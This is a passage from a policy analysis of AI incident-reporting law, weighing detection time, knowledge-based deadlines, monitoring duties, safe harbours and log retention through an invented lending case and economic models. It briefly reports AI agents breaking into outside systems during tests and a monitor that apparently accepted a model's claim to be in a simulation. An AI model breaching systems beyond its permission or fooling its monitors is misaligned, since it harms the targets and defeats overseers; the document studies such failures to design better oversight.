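The effort lies in working out when the failure started. Engineers may need an hour to date a sudden fault that followed an update, but could need weeks for a gradual one. A company that doesn't know the start date should be able to give a range. If the lender's logs go back only to June, it could state that the fault began after its last satisfactory check and no later than 1 June.

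The lender also has a financial reason to choose a late date, because each earlier month adds about 30 people who might claim compensation. The draft form reduces this incentive a little by stating that a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. An authority could reduce it further by comparing the chosen date with the model's update history, which is hard to change later.

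### Requiring an explanation for long delays

The GDPR requires an explanation when a notification is late. Legislators could extend that duty to cover the time before awareness, for example by requiring an explanation whenever a failure took more than 90 days to find. The lender would then have to explain 275 days that Article 73 does not currently cover.

Such a rule could easily produce empty answers, such as a lawyer's statement that the fault was subtle and that no earlier signal was available. The authority would do better to ask for facts: how the company found the failure, when it last ran a check that could have revealed it, and whether it had received any earlier complaints. The nuclear rule already requires operators to report how a failure was discovered.

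The lender could probably prepare these answers in a day or two if it kept good records. The legal risk is a larger burden, because the answers could help an authority prove that the lender had neglected its monitoring. Companies would therefore have a reason to say as little as possible, unless a safe harbour limited how authorities could use the information.

### Requiring a look-back after each discovery

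A company that finds one old failure may have others with the same cause. The nuclear rule requires operators to mention similar earlier events at the plant, but only those they already know about. A look-back duty would require a company to search for related failures it hasn't yet found.

A useful search by the lender would cover earlier versions of the model and any other loan products that use it. It would also identify the people wrongly rejected, which would take the most work. Between 1 March and 1 December, the lender rejected about 3,025 applicants from the affected group, of whom about 275 should have got a loan. If a person took 20 minutes to review each file, the work would take about 1,000 hours, or around half a year for one full-time employee. Running a repaired model on the old applications would be much quicker, but the lender could do this only if it had kept the data.

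A legal duty would therefore need limits. It could require the company to test a sample first and review everything only if the sample revealed more cases. It could also set a maximum period, as the nuclear rule does. Without limits, every discovery might require a search through years of records, and a small company could spend more on the search than on repairing the fault.

### Requiring faster notice while harm continues

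The lender's model may still be rejecting one extra person a day when the analyst discovers the fault. A limit of 3 days for continuing harm and 15 days for failures that have ended would follow the nuclear rule's distinction.

The lender can stop the harm much faster than the authority can. Article 20 already requires a provider to take corrective action immediately if it has reason to think its system breaches the Act. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think the system poses certain risks, including risks to fundamental rights, must suspend its use and inform the authority without undue delay. Notifying the authority sooner would help mainly when a company doubted the evidence or kept the model running because switching it off was expensive. In this case, it could prevent at most 12 wrongful rejections.

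The shorter limit would lead to more hurried reports and more false alarms, since three days may not be enough to rule out an innocent explanation for a difference in approval rates. Companies could also avoid the shorter limit by switching the system off, which would usually be good. The law would need to define "continuing" by whether the system is still making faulty decisions. Otherwise, a company and its regulator could argue over whether the harm continues for a person who still has no loan.

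### Requiring longer log retention

If the lender had kept its logs for a year, it would have preserved the whole record, with about three months to spare for the investigation. Storing text records for that long would cost very little. If the lender made 1,000 loan decisions a day and each produced 100 kilobytes of logs, a year's logs would take up about 37 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Medical images or the full records of AI agents would need far more space.

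The risk to privacy is the greater drawback. The same lender would hold logs on about 1.1 million applications at any one time under a three-year rule, compared with about 180,000 under a six-month rule, so a break-in could expose roughly six times as many records. Removing names would help, but Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that companies had tried to anonymise.

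A uniform three-year rule therefore seems excessive. The law could instead require a company to keep logs for at least the time between checks of its system plus the time needed to investigate. A lender that compared approval rates once a year might have to keep its logs for 15 months, while one that compared them every month could delete most of its logs much sooner. A company would also have to stop deleting logs as soon as it suspected a failure.

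Keeping records longer does not by itself help anyone find a failure sooner. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler makes this point about Anthropic's break-ins, where the evidence sat in the company's own records until a competitor's disclosure prompted a search. The firm warns that if nobody reviews the records, they may be useful only for proving, after the damage is done, what happened. If the lender had kept every log since March but still compared approval rates only in December, it could have identified all 275 people, but it would have rejected just as many.

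## Whether a clock that starts at knowledge discourages looking

The lender in the invented case had to report its discriminatory model because an analyst compared approval rates. If nobody had ever made the comparison, the lender might never have had to report anything. Reporting deadlines could therefore discourage companies from monitoring their own systems. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

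1. Reporting a failure is costly.
2. A company has to report only the failures it knows about.
3. Looking for failures produces knowledge of them.
4. A company can therefore save money by not looking.

### The premises

Reporting usually makes work for the lender, which has to prepare the report, answer the authority's questions and perhaps deal with claims from rejected applicants. The effect on lawsuits is less certain. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that reporting AI incidents could open companies to litigation. A director at The Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, disagreed, saying that a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. That would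 help a lender that repaired its model promptly, but not one that reported the fault and kept using the model.

Most of the laws compared so far require companies to report only failures they know about, except those that use constructive knowledge. Not knowing about a failure exempts a company only from the duty to report it, so the lender could still be liable under equality law for discrimination it had never looked for.

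Companies can learn of AI failures from outsiders as well as from their own monitoring. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compares 24 AI incidents that organisations detected through internal monitoring with 456 that outsiders identified. A company that doesn't look for failures may therefore still hear about them, but at a worse time. The true share of internal discoveries is probably higher, since companies can fix faults without disclosing them.

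What a company knows can also be held against it later. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which OpenAI's systems flagged a user's violent conversations and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The user later carried out a school shooting. If OpenAI had not screened the conversations, it would have had no warning to mishandle.

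Even if all three premises hold, a company may still gain by looking for failures, because it can fix them sooner and avoid a worse exposure later.

### When a company gains from looking

Suppose the lender's model has a fault that nobody there has noticed. Four quantities matter:

- q, the chance that outsiders expose the fault
- F, the cost to the lender if they do
- S, the saving from repairing the fault early
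- R, the cost of reporting it

Assume that a search is free and certain to find the fault, and that reporting the fault spares the lender the cost of exposure. The lender then gains from looking if:

qF + S > R

If F is €10 million, S is €0.5 million and R is €2 million, the lender doesn't look when the chance of exposure is 10%. The left side is then €1.5 million, which is less than R. At 20% it is €2.5 million, so the lender looks. The break-even point is 15%. If reporting cost only €1 million, the lender would look even at 10%.

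If a failure has a 10% chance of being exposed each year, the chance over three years is about 27%. A lender that plans that far ahead would therefore look for failures now, but a manager who expects to change jobs next spring might not.

For a failure that has already ended, early repair saves nothing, so S is zero and the break-even point rises to 20%. Reporting duties are therefore most likely to discourage searches for past failures, like Anthropic's. Anthropic searched after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face had made outside scrutiny of other developers' tests more likely. The timing fits the model, but it fits equally well if Anthropic hadn't thought of the problem before.

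Outsiders can also expose old failures. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. The paper also quotes OpenAI as saying that it is notifying "dozens of third parties" while it reviews its logs, so one search can lead to a lot of reporting.

In practice, the lender doesn't know whether there is a fault to find. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of one, and outsiders would expose a fault 20% of the time, a search is worth 10% of €0.5 million, or €50,000. Without a duty to report, it would be worth up to €250,000, assuming a quiet repair also prevented exposure. A search that cost €100,000 would therefore be worthwhile only without the duty. The duty can reduce monitoring even when finding a fault would benefit the lender.

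### The economic theory

The standard model of self-reporting assumes that people already know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, suppose that an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on those it finds to have done harm. Someone who confesses pays r instead. People who are indifferent to risk confess if r is no more than ps. If the sanction is €10 million and the chance of examination is 20%, they will confess if they have to pay €2 million or less for doing so.

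Setting the penalty for confessing, r, equal to the expected penalty for staying silent, ps, leaves the expected penalty for doing harm unchanged, so the same people do it as before. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who confess. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that a good system of self-reporting is better than none unless processing the reports costs too much.

They acknowledge that some people don't report because they don't understand what they have done, such as a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxin. The lender is in the same position until its analyst compares the approval rates. The result therefore supports lenient treatment of companies that report, but doesn't settle how to make companies look for failures.

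*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) addressed that problem for crimes by employees. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example. If a company doesn't monitor its staff, five employees break the law and the authorities have a 1/5 chance of detecting each offence, so the company can expect one fine. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to 1/2, so the company can expect 1.5 fines. Monitoring prevents two offences but increases the company's expected fines. Raising the fine doesn't help, because the extra half a fine gets larger as well.

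This doesn't fully carry over to AI, because monitoring deters employees, who fear being caught, but doesn't deter a credit-scoring model. The nearest equivalent to deterrence is early repair, which leaves fewer people who can claim compensation. Monitoring should therefore benefit a company most when a fault is still doing harm and the company would otherwise have to compensate the people affected.

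A company might also look, repair the fault and say nothing. The table shows the lender's expected cost under two different costs of being caught hiding a fault. The figures use a 10% chance of exposure and subtract the €0.5 million saved by early repair.

| What the lender does | Hiding costs €12 million if exposed | Hiding costs €30 million if exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | €1.0 million | €1.0 million |
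| Looks and reports | €1.5 million | €1.5 million |
| Looks, repairs and stays silent | €0.7 million | €2.5 million |

With the lower penalty, the lender looks for failures and hides what it finds. Raising the penalty was meant to make the lender report, but it makes the lender stop looking, so the authority still gets no report and the lender no longer repairs the model.

An authority would struggle to avoid discouraging firms from looking for failures if it couldn't tell whether a firm that reported nothing had concealed a failure or never known of one. Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, model a regulator whose audits cannot distinguish a firm that concealed a breach from one that never knew of it. They find that it may be difficult to set a sanction at which the law benefits society, even on optimistic assumptions about how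 much reporting reduces losses.

The regulator could impose the same penalty for an unreported fault whether or not the lender knew about it. If that penalty were €30 million, not looking would cost the lender €3 million on average, so it would look and report. But a careful lender that searched and missed the fault would pay the same penalty.

Reporting duties might even lead to too much monitoring. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a separate model in which firms under a sharing duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. But depending on enforcement, firms may shift their priorities from detection to prevention. Economic theory thus gives a reason to worry about knowledge triggers but doesn't establish that they reduce monitoring overall.

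### What the evidence measures

A direct test would compare how much companies spent on monitoring, or how often they checked their systems, before and after a reporting duty began. The best-known studies do not measure either of these.

Everhart and colleagues (2025), in the *BMJ*, examined about 4.4 million reports that medical device manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date the manufacturer learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. About 71% of the reports arrived within the 30 days allowed, 4.5% took 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The researchers could not calculate a delay for the rest. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

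The study shows that a deadline doesn't guarantee prompt reports even after a company knows about an event. It measures time from when manufacturers learned of an event, so it can't show whether they avoided finding out. A manufacturer that made it hard for hospitals to complain could look more punctual than one that answered every call.

Studies of breach notification laws mostly measure harm to consumers. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the different dates on which American states adopted such laws to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Companies may have improved their security, or notified customers may have protected themselves sooner, so the estimate doesn't show whether companies found breaches faster. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, a study of unreported breaches by Bisogni, Asghari and Van Eeten, describes the effect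 of these laws on security practices as still debated.

Aviation has the most developed protections for people who report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's system within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, unless the case involves a crime, an accident or a recent earlier violation. The 10 days can start when the pilot should have known about the violation, so deliberate ignorance doesn't extend the deadline.

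Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. They also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. A bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass, so this high rate is evidence that people report what they notice. It may be weak evidence about failures that nobody notices without a search.

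A less well-known FAA rule protects airlines that look for problems in their own flights. Airlines can join a programme in which they routinely analyse flight recorder data, for example to find landings that were too fast. The FAA doesn't use data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. This is a closer precedent for AI monitoring than the NASA scheme, because an airline can search thousands of ordinary flights without creating evidence for a fine.

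*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* classifies 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring article, against 5.3% of the other incidents. The paper warns that the internal sample is small and that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in general. The comparison is also partly circular, because a company that detects an incident through monitoring has already done much of what the article requires.

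Weak monitoring at a company doesn't prove that reporting duties discouraged it from looking. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases, according to *Deviant Machines*, but cost or an oversight could explain that. The AI Act's deadline for high-risk systems can hardly have caused the long delays seen so far, because it doesn't yet require anyone to report.

### Duties to monitor and lower penalties

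The most direct reply is to make monitoring a duty of its own, so that a company which avoids looking breaks the law whether or not there was anything to find. Arlen and Kraakman favour combining such a duty with a lower penalty for companies that fulfil it. Suppose each offence in their example does €1 million of harm. They would divide the harm by the probability of detection:

- A company that didn't monitor pays €5 million for each offence the authorities detect. With five offences and a 1/5 probability of detection, it expects to pay €5 million.
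- A company that monitored properly and reported what it found pays €2 million for each. With three offences and a probability of 1/2, it expects to pay €3 million.

The company now saves €2 million by monitoring, which equals the harm the two prevented offences would have done. It will monitor if monitoring costs less than €2 million, which is also when society would want it to.

However, the company must also have a reason to report an offence once it has found one. Reporting costs €2 million, while the expected cost of silence is €5 million multiplied by the chance that the authorities find out. If that chance is below 40%, silence costs less, so the €5 million penalty would have to rise further to make reporting worthwhile.

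The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to judge whether the monitoring was good enough. *Organizational Misconduct*, a law article, argues that courts and agencies know too little about how well internal controls work, so companies adopt largely cosmetic ones that reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. For example, a lender could produce a monthly fairness report that nobody reads. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts may set the standard badly, but point out that even a poorly specified duty produces some monitoring, whereas ordinary liability may produce none.

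Lower penalties for prompt reports are easier to administer. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the discount should be larger when the authority is less likely to find the offence without a report. If that chance is one in ten, the discount should be 90%. They observe that real discounts are often modest even when the chance of punishment is low.

A discount can also reward the search itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the part of a fine that reflects a violation's seriousness if a company found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme and meets the other conditions. A company that found it some other way gets 75% off that part. Either way, the company must normally disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it. An AI regulator could copy this difference in discounts, which gives companies a reason to search even if they would have reported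 anyway.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour goes further and limits how others can use what a company reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith.

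Arlen and Kraakman examine a rule that bars the government from using a company's own findings against it. They doubt that companies would trust officials to ignore the findings after learning of them. Even if the rule worked, only companies that the government caught independently would pay fines, so the fines would have to be very large, and some companies could not afford them.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends piloting safe harbours as part of a larger reform. It notes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already require incident reports. The right-hand column, which is not part of the brief, applies the lender's model to the brief's seven recommendations.

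| GovAI's recommendation | Likely effect on the incentive to look |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Weaker, because a search can turn up more reportable events |
| Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Mixed: reports lead to more scrutiny, but investigators may expose other failures |
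| Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to their source | Stronger, because outsiders can identify the developer |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Stronger, because evidence of a missed failure survives |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Stronger, because reporting costs less |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Mixed: each report creates more work, but the lessons show others where to look |

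The recommendations therefore work better together than separately. If a legislature required reports of near misses but dropped the safe harbours and the data rules, it would become more burdensome to look for failures, while the risk of not knowing about them would be no greater than before.

Gomez and colleagues give a reason not to rely on voluntary reports. They tested eight criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases and identified what they call "detection asymmetry". For most types of incident, the developer is almost the only party that can see the danger before it does harm, and it has the least incentive to report it. If a model helps someone with a biological weapon, the developer may have a record of the conversation but not know what happened next, while a health authority may see the victims without knowing that a model was involved.

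They conclude that reporting should be mandatory and would require immediate reports of some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, before anyone has confirmed harm. This addresses developers that know about a danger and keep quiet. But when only the developer can see a danger, it also decides how closely to watch for it, and a duty to report what it sees doesn't determine how closely it watches. The criteria leave out detection latency on the ground that it is a property of the monitoring, not the incident. That is reasonable for deciding how urgent a known incident is, but the criteria can't be applied to an incident that nobody detects.

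### Leniency and the people harmed

The lender wrongly rejected about 275 people. If a safe harbour kept the lender's report out of court, those people would lose what may be their best evidence, and some would never learn they had a claim. There is also an economic objection. Arlen and Kraakman argue that a company should pay for all the harm its activities cause, even if it monitored them well, because otherwise its prices are too low and it does too much of the harmful activity.

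A regulator can meet both objections by waiving its fine and leaving compensation unchanged. Suppose the lender's €2 million cost of reporting consists of €1.2 million in compensation and a fine of €0.8 million. Without the fine, reporting costs €1.2 million, which is less than the €1.5 million the lender gains from looking when the chance of exposure is 10%. The lender therefore looks, and the applicants keep their claims in full.

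If compensation made up €1.8 million of the cost, waiving the fine would not be enough to make the lender look. The applicants would then have a 10% chance of sharing €1.8 million, worth €180,000 on average. As a group, they would do better under a law that capped their compensation at €1.4 million, because the lender would then search. But it would be hard to justify making people with a valid claim accept less so that the company that harmed them will look for its mistakes. A duty to monitor or a greater chance of outside exposure can make looking worthwhile without reducing anyone's claim.

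## Whether the law should limit detection time

Many companies in the EU already have a legal duty to look for failures, but almost none of these duties limit how long a company may take to find one. A company can therefore monitor its system as required and still find a fault nine months after it began.

### Existing duties to monitor

For high-risk AI systems, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse performance data, and Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a system in line with its instructions for use. Neither article specifies how often, and neither will have practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The instructions can set an interval. If a hiring system's instructions tell employers to compare results across age groups every month, an employer that never does so breaks Article 26(5). But the provider writes the instructions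 and has a reason to require little monitoring, since customers may prefer a product that needs less of it.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models must carry out "appropriate" monitoring. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* lists eleven example methods, including collecting feedback from users, paying outsiders who report flaws and watching public forums. Signatories must take the list into account but can choose among the methods. They must also review outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, but the Code sets no interval for this. This monitoring starts only when a model reaches the market. A separate duty to track serious incidents covers the model's whole life, but it might have done little to help detect Anthropic's January break-in, which happened in a test whose records nobody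 had reviewed.

Cybersecurity rules are a little more specific. Article 32 of the GDPR requires regular tests of security measures. Article 10 of DORA requires financial firms to have mechanisms that detect anomalies promptly, with set thresholds for raising an alert. A 2024 regulation under NIS2, which covers cloud providers, search engines, social networks and some other digital businesses, calls for automated monitoring where feasible. It also requires these businesses to minimize false alarms and missed events, and to check for recurring incidents every three months.

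Authorities can enforce words as vague as "regular" after a long failure. In October 2020 the British data protection authority fined the hotel company Marriott £18.4 million over an intrusion that began in 2014 and was discovered by Marriott in September 2018. The authority listed failings including insufficient monitoring of databases and privileged accounts. The fine covered only the months after May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. Regulators can therefore already punish slow detection of a data breach under European law, but they do so through the duty to keep data secure, which doesn't extend to a model that merely gives wrong answers.

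Makers of medical devices must follow a written surveillance plan, but they choose the observation period for trend reporting. The Medical Device Regulation does require a periodic safety report, at least once a year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for the class below. The X-ray company in the invented case would probably have to produce the yearly report. Its analyst found the fault while preparing annual figures, so a yearly review would still allow a delay of 273 days.

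Article 8 of the Digital Services Act weighs against a limit on detection time, because it forbids authorities to impose a general duty on online services to monitor what users send or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. The ban protects users' privacy and speech, and it concerns what users do rather than how well the service's own systems work. A rule that made a platform read every private message would probably be unlawful, whereas a monthly test of whether its recommendations steer teenagers towards videos about self-harm would examine the platform's own conduct.

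Chatbots make this distinction harder to draw, because nobody can judge a chatbot's answer without reading the question. Whether Article 8 protects those questions depends on whether the chatbot counts as an intermediary service. Under Article 7, a platform that voluntarily searches for illegal content in good faith doesn't lose its protection from liability by doing so, which removes one reason not to look.

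### Rules that set an interval

A few rules do set how often an organization must search for problems. CISA's *BOD 23-01*, an October 2022 order, requires civilian US government agencies to search their networks for connected devices every 7 days and to start scanning those devices for security flaws every 14 days. CISA accepts that a large agency may not finish a scan in 14 days, but still expects it to start scans at regular intervals.

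BOD 23-01 appears to still be in force. CISA issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, in June 2026, but it replaced two other directives, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Tenable. In October, an industry coalition cited BOD 23-01 among CISA's earlier directives, as Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*.

The payment card industry's security standard binds shops and payment firms by contract. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, sets several intervals for security checks. In drug safety, European guidance from 2012 recommended how often to screen the EU's database of suspected side effects.

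| Rule | What to check | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 23-01 | Devices on the network | 7 days |
| BOD 23-01 | Security flaws on those devices | 14 days |
| Payment card standard | Security logs | Daily |
| Payment card standard | Changes to critical files | Weekly |
| Payment card standard | Security flaws | 3 months |
| NIS2 regulation of 2024 | Recurring incidents | 3 months |
| Drug safety guidance | Unusual numbers of suspected side effects | Monthly, or every two weeks for medicines under additional monitoring |

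Most of these searches look for something a machine can recognise, such as an unknown device or an altered file. Drug safety screening is the most similar to the problem of AI failures, because it looks for a pattern that no single report reveals. The monthly statistics only raise a suspicion, and people then have to work out whether the medicine is responsible.

A required interval between checks is easy to supervise. Under BOD 23-01, agencies send CISA data on how often, how rigorously and how completely they scan, so CISA can automate much of its oversight. It has less power to act on what it finds. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of 102 agencies had not fully carried out a directive on cloud security by its June 2025 deadline, and 78 still had not by February 2026. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of authority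 to compel them. These figures concern security settings rather than scanning, but an AI regulator without sanctions could face similar noncompliance.

### Why frequent checks can be slow

A maximum detection time governs the result of a company's checks rather than how often it runs them. A lender can prove that it ran a check every week, even if the checks found nothing, but even a careful lender can't guarantee that it will find every fault within 30 days.

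Checking more often can even delay the discovery of a fault. The lender in the earlier example gets 40 applications a day from a minority group and should reject 10, but its faulty model rejects 11. Suppose each check looks only at decisions made since the last check and raises an alarm if rejections are at least three standard deviations above normal, which would rarely happen by chance.

| Check | Normal rejections | Expected with the fault | Alarm at | Chance that one check finds the fault | Average time to find it |
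|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 70 | 77 | 92 | 3% | About 8 months |
| Monthly | 300 | 330 | 345 | 17% | About 6 months |
| Quarterly | 910 | 1,001 | 989 | 68% | About 4 months |

The times in the table assume that the fault starts just after a check. The weekly check is the slowest because one week's decisions contain too little evidence, and the lender discards it before the next check. A running total such as CUSUM solves this by carrying the evidence forward. A law that required only weekly checks would allow the slowest method in the table.

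Repeating a check also doesn't help if it misses the same thing every time. Anthropic's routine monitor would have been just as likely to accept a model's claim to be in a simulation if it had run every hour. A useful rule would therefore have to specify how often to run the check, how large a fault it must be able to find, and how reliably it must find it.

### The case for regulating detection time

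In the invented cases of the X-ray company and the lender, about 95% of the delay came before detection. The pattern is more mixed in real break-ins by AI agents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. A limit on detection time would not have shortened the month OpenAI waited. It would help more with faults that nobody notices, such as a gradual loss of accuracy or a safeguard that has been off for a year.

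Companies also have more control over detection time than over most other causes of harm, since they decide how much to check. Left alone, they will tend to check too little, because other people bear part of the harm. Suppose a check costs €2,000 and always finds a fault if there is one. Faults arise at random about once every two years (730 days), and each does €1,000 of harm a day until someone finds it. With T days between checks, a fault lasts T/2 days on average, so checking and harm together cost this much per day:

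2,000/T + (1,000/730) × T/2

The total is lowest when T is √(2 × 2,000 × 730/1,000), or about 54 days. If the company bears only a quarter of the harm, because few victims claim compensation, its own costs are lowest at 108 days. It then checks half as often as would be best for everyone. Making it pay for all the harm would correct this, but only if the victims find out about the harm.

Detecting a failure quickly matters most when the harm continues, as with the lender's model. A break-in may do most of its damage within hours, so finding it each day sooner doesn't prevent the same amount of harm.

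### Objections and replies

An authority can't easily enforce a 90-day limit if nobody can tell when the fault began. It could instead test a company's monitoring with a planted fault, whose start date is known. DORA already requires a similar test of selected financial firms, which must undergo a simulated attack at least every three years while the staff who defend the systems are given no warning. An AI provider could replay last year's decisions on a separate copy of its data, so that no customer is affected, add some wrong decisions and record how long its monitoring takes to detect them. Companies might tune their monitors to the kinds of fault they expect in the test, so the authority would have to vary the faults.

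A single limit also can't suit both a sudden crash and a loan that defaults after a year. The law could set several limits, but they would have to depend on what the system does and how soon its mistakes become visible, because nobody can classify an AI fault before finding it. Deadlines for fixing security flaws can depend on the flaw itself. BOD 26-04 sorts flaws by four yes-or-no questions into 16 combinations, with deadlines that range from three days to the next system upgrade. According to Tenable, CISA found at one large agency that 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for the upgrade. CISA can answer three of the four questions in advance because somebody has already found the flaw.

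A very short limit would be realistic for some failures. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' platforms for about 11 months. If the company had sent each platform a harmless test message every day, worded to trigger the filters, it would probably have discovered the gap within a day. Such a test needs no data on outcomes and gives few false alarms, but the company must know every place where the safeguard should be running.

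False alarms are a larger problem for statistical monitoring. Suppose a company compares 20 groups of customers every week, using a test that gives a false alarm 1% of the time. It gets about ten false alarms a year. If a real fault arises once every two years, 95% of the alarms are false even if the test catches every fault, and staff may learn to dismiss them all. The company can reduce the problem by checking each alarm against more data before acting on it, or by using a stricter threshold, which adds relatively little delay. The law should state that an unconfirmed alarm is not an incident, or the regulator will receive the false alarms too.

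Small firms would pay proportionately more, since designing a monitoring system costs about as much for 50 customers as for 5 million. Under the cost model above, firms should check less often when less harm is at stake. If a fault does a hundredth of the harm, the best interval is ten times as long, about 540 days instead of 54. That is efficient but hard on the customers, because a person wrongly refused by a small lender is as badly off as one wrongly refused by a bank. It seems better to have the provider do most of the monitoring, since it can spread the cost over all its customers, and to require deployers to supply the data. The Code of Practice already allows simplified compliance for small developers and lets them ask the AI Office for help with monitoring.

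The hardest objection to answer is that a limit on detection time could reduce users' privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes, and a company under pressure to find harmful exchanges quickly would have reason to read more conversations. Automated screening helps, because staff then see only the flagged conversations, and the Code lists privacy-preserving logging among its methods. But if a service handles 10 million conversations a day and its screening wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, staff could still read 10,000 innocent conversations a day.

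Many failures can be found without reading private conversations, for example by checking the brightness of X-ray images, comparing approval rates, testing a filter or reviewing a developer's own test records. The privacy objection is therefore a good reason to exclude users' conversations from a detection limit, but a weak one against regulating detection in general.

### Five designs compared

Legislators could regulate detection time in at least five ways. The ratings in this table are judgements, since the designs are largely untested on AI failures.

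| Design | Enforceability | Incentive to look | Cost | Fit to gradual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum detection time | Weak, because the authority must date the onset | Strong before the limit expires, negative afterwards | High if the limit is short | Poor |
| Required checking frequency | Strong, because records show each check | Moderate, because a poor check also counts | Predictable | Good if the rule specifies what size of fault to find |
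| Constructive knowledge | Moderate, because experts will dispute the date | Strong if companies can predict the standard | Low until there is a dispute | Moderate |
| Disclosure of latency | Strong on whether a company gives dates, weak on their accuracy | Weak | Low | Moderate, if companies can give a range |
| Penalties that rise with avoidable latency | Moderate, for the same reason as constructive knowledge | Strong early on, weaker as the penalty builds up | High for each case | Moderate |

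The lender's fault began on 1 March, and its analyst found it on 1 December. Under a 90-day limit on detection time, the lender would have unknowingly broken the law on 30 May. After that, anyone who found the fault would also have found proof of the breach. A strict limit therefore discourages searching for a fault after the deadline, when the people affected most need it found, unless the authority enforces the limit mainly through planted faults.

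If the law had required a quarterly comparison, the lender would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding the fault at the start of July. Finding it then would have spared roughly 150 people a wrongful rejection. If the lender had skipped a check, the authority could also have punished it before anyone knew whether there was a fault. Of the other designs, only planted-fault testing allows this.

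Constructive knowledge would work well with a required frequency of checks, because the requirement would settle most of the argument about what a careful lender does. If a careful lender would have found the fault by 1 July, the report was due on 16 July, and the actual lender's report of 16 December was five months late.

Disclosure takes little effort but can mislead. After Anthropic's first search, its longest known delay in detecting a break-in was at most 114 days. Runs that the search had missed raised that figure to at least 182 days, so the company's record looked worse because it had searched more thoroughly. A regulator that published such figures would also need to publish how many records each company had searched, or the companies that searched least would appear to perform best.

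Penalties that rise with avoidable latency have no sudden jump at a fixed limit. If the fine were €5,000 for each avoidable day and a careful lender would have found the fault on 1 July, the lender would owe €765,000 for 153 days. If the court chose 1 October instead, the lender would owe €305,000. As with constructive knowledge, the authority has to reconstruct when careful monitoring would have found the fault, but a mistake about the date changes the amount of the fine rather than deciding the whole case. But the fine for confirming a suspected old fault grows each day, so the law would also need a discount for faults that companies find themselves.

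Requiring checks at a set frequency, with a minimum standard of accuracy, seems the best starting point for gradual failures. A maximum detection time is worth having for safeguards that a company can test directly. Higher penalties for longer delays would be easier to justify later, once authorities had enough disclosed dates to judge which delays were avoidable.

The law could also set a maximum detection time without knowing when the failure began, by counting from a public event. Under BOD 26-04, if attackers are known to exploit a flaw that gives them full control of a system, agencies must repair it within three days and, in the same period, check whether anyone has already broken in. AI law could similarly give developers 30 days to search their own records after one of them disclosed a serious incident. Anthropic's quick first search suggests that this is feasible, but that search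 missed a break-in, so a deadline can make a company search but can't ensure that it finds everything.

### Detection by outsiders

A law on detection could also help other people find failures. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, but a rejected loan applicant who does not know how the lender treated other applicants has little to put in the complaint.

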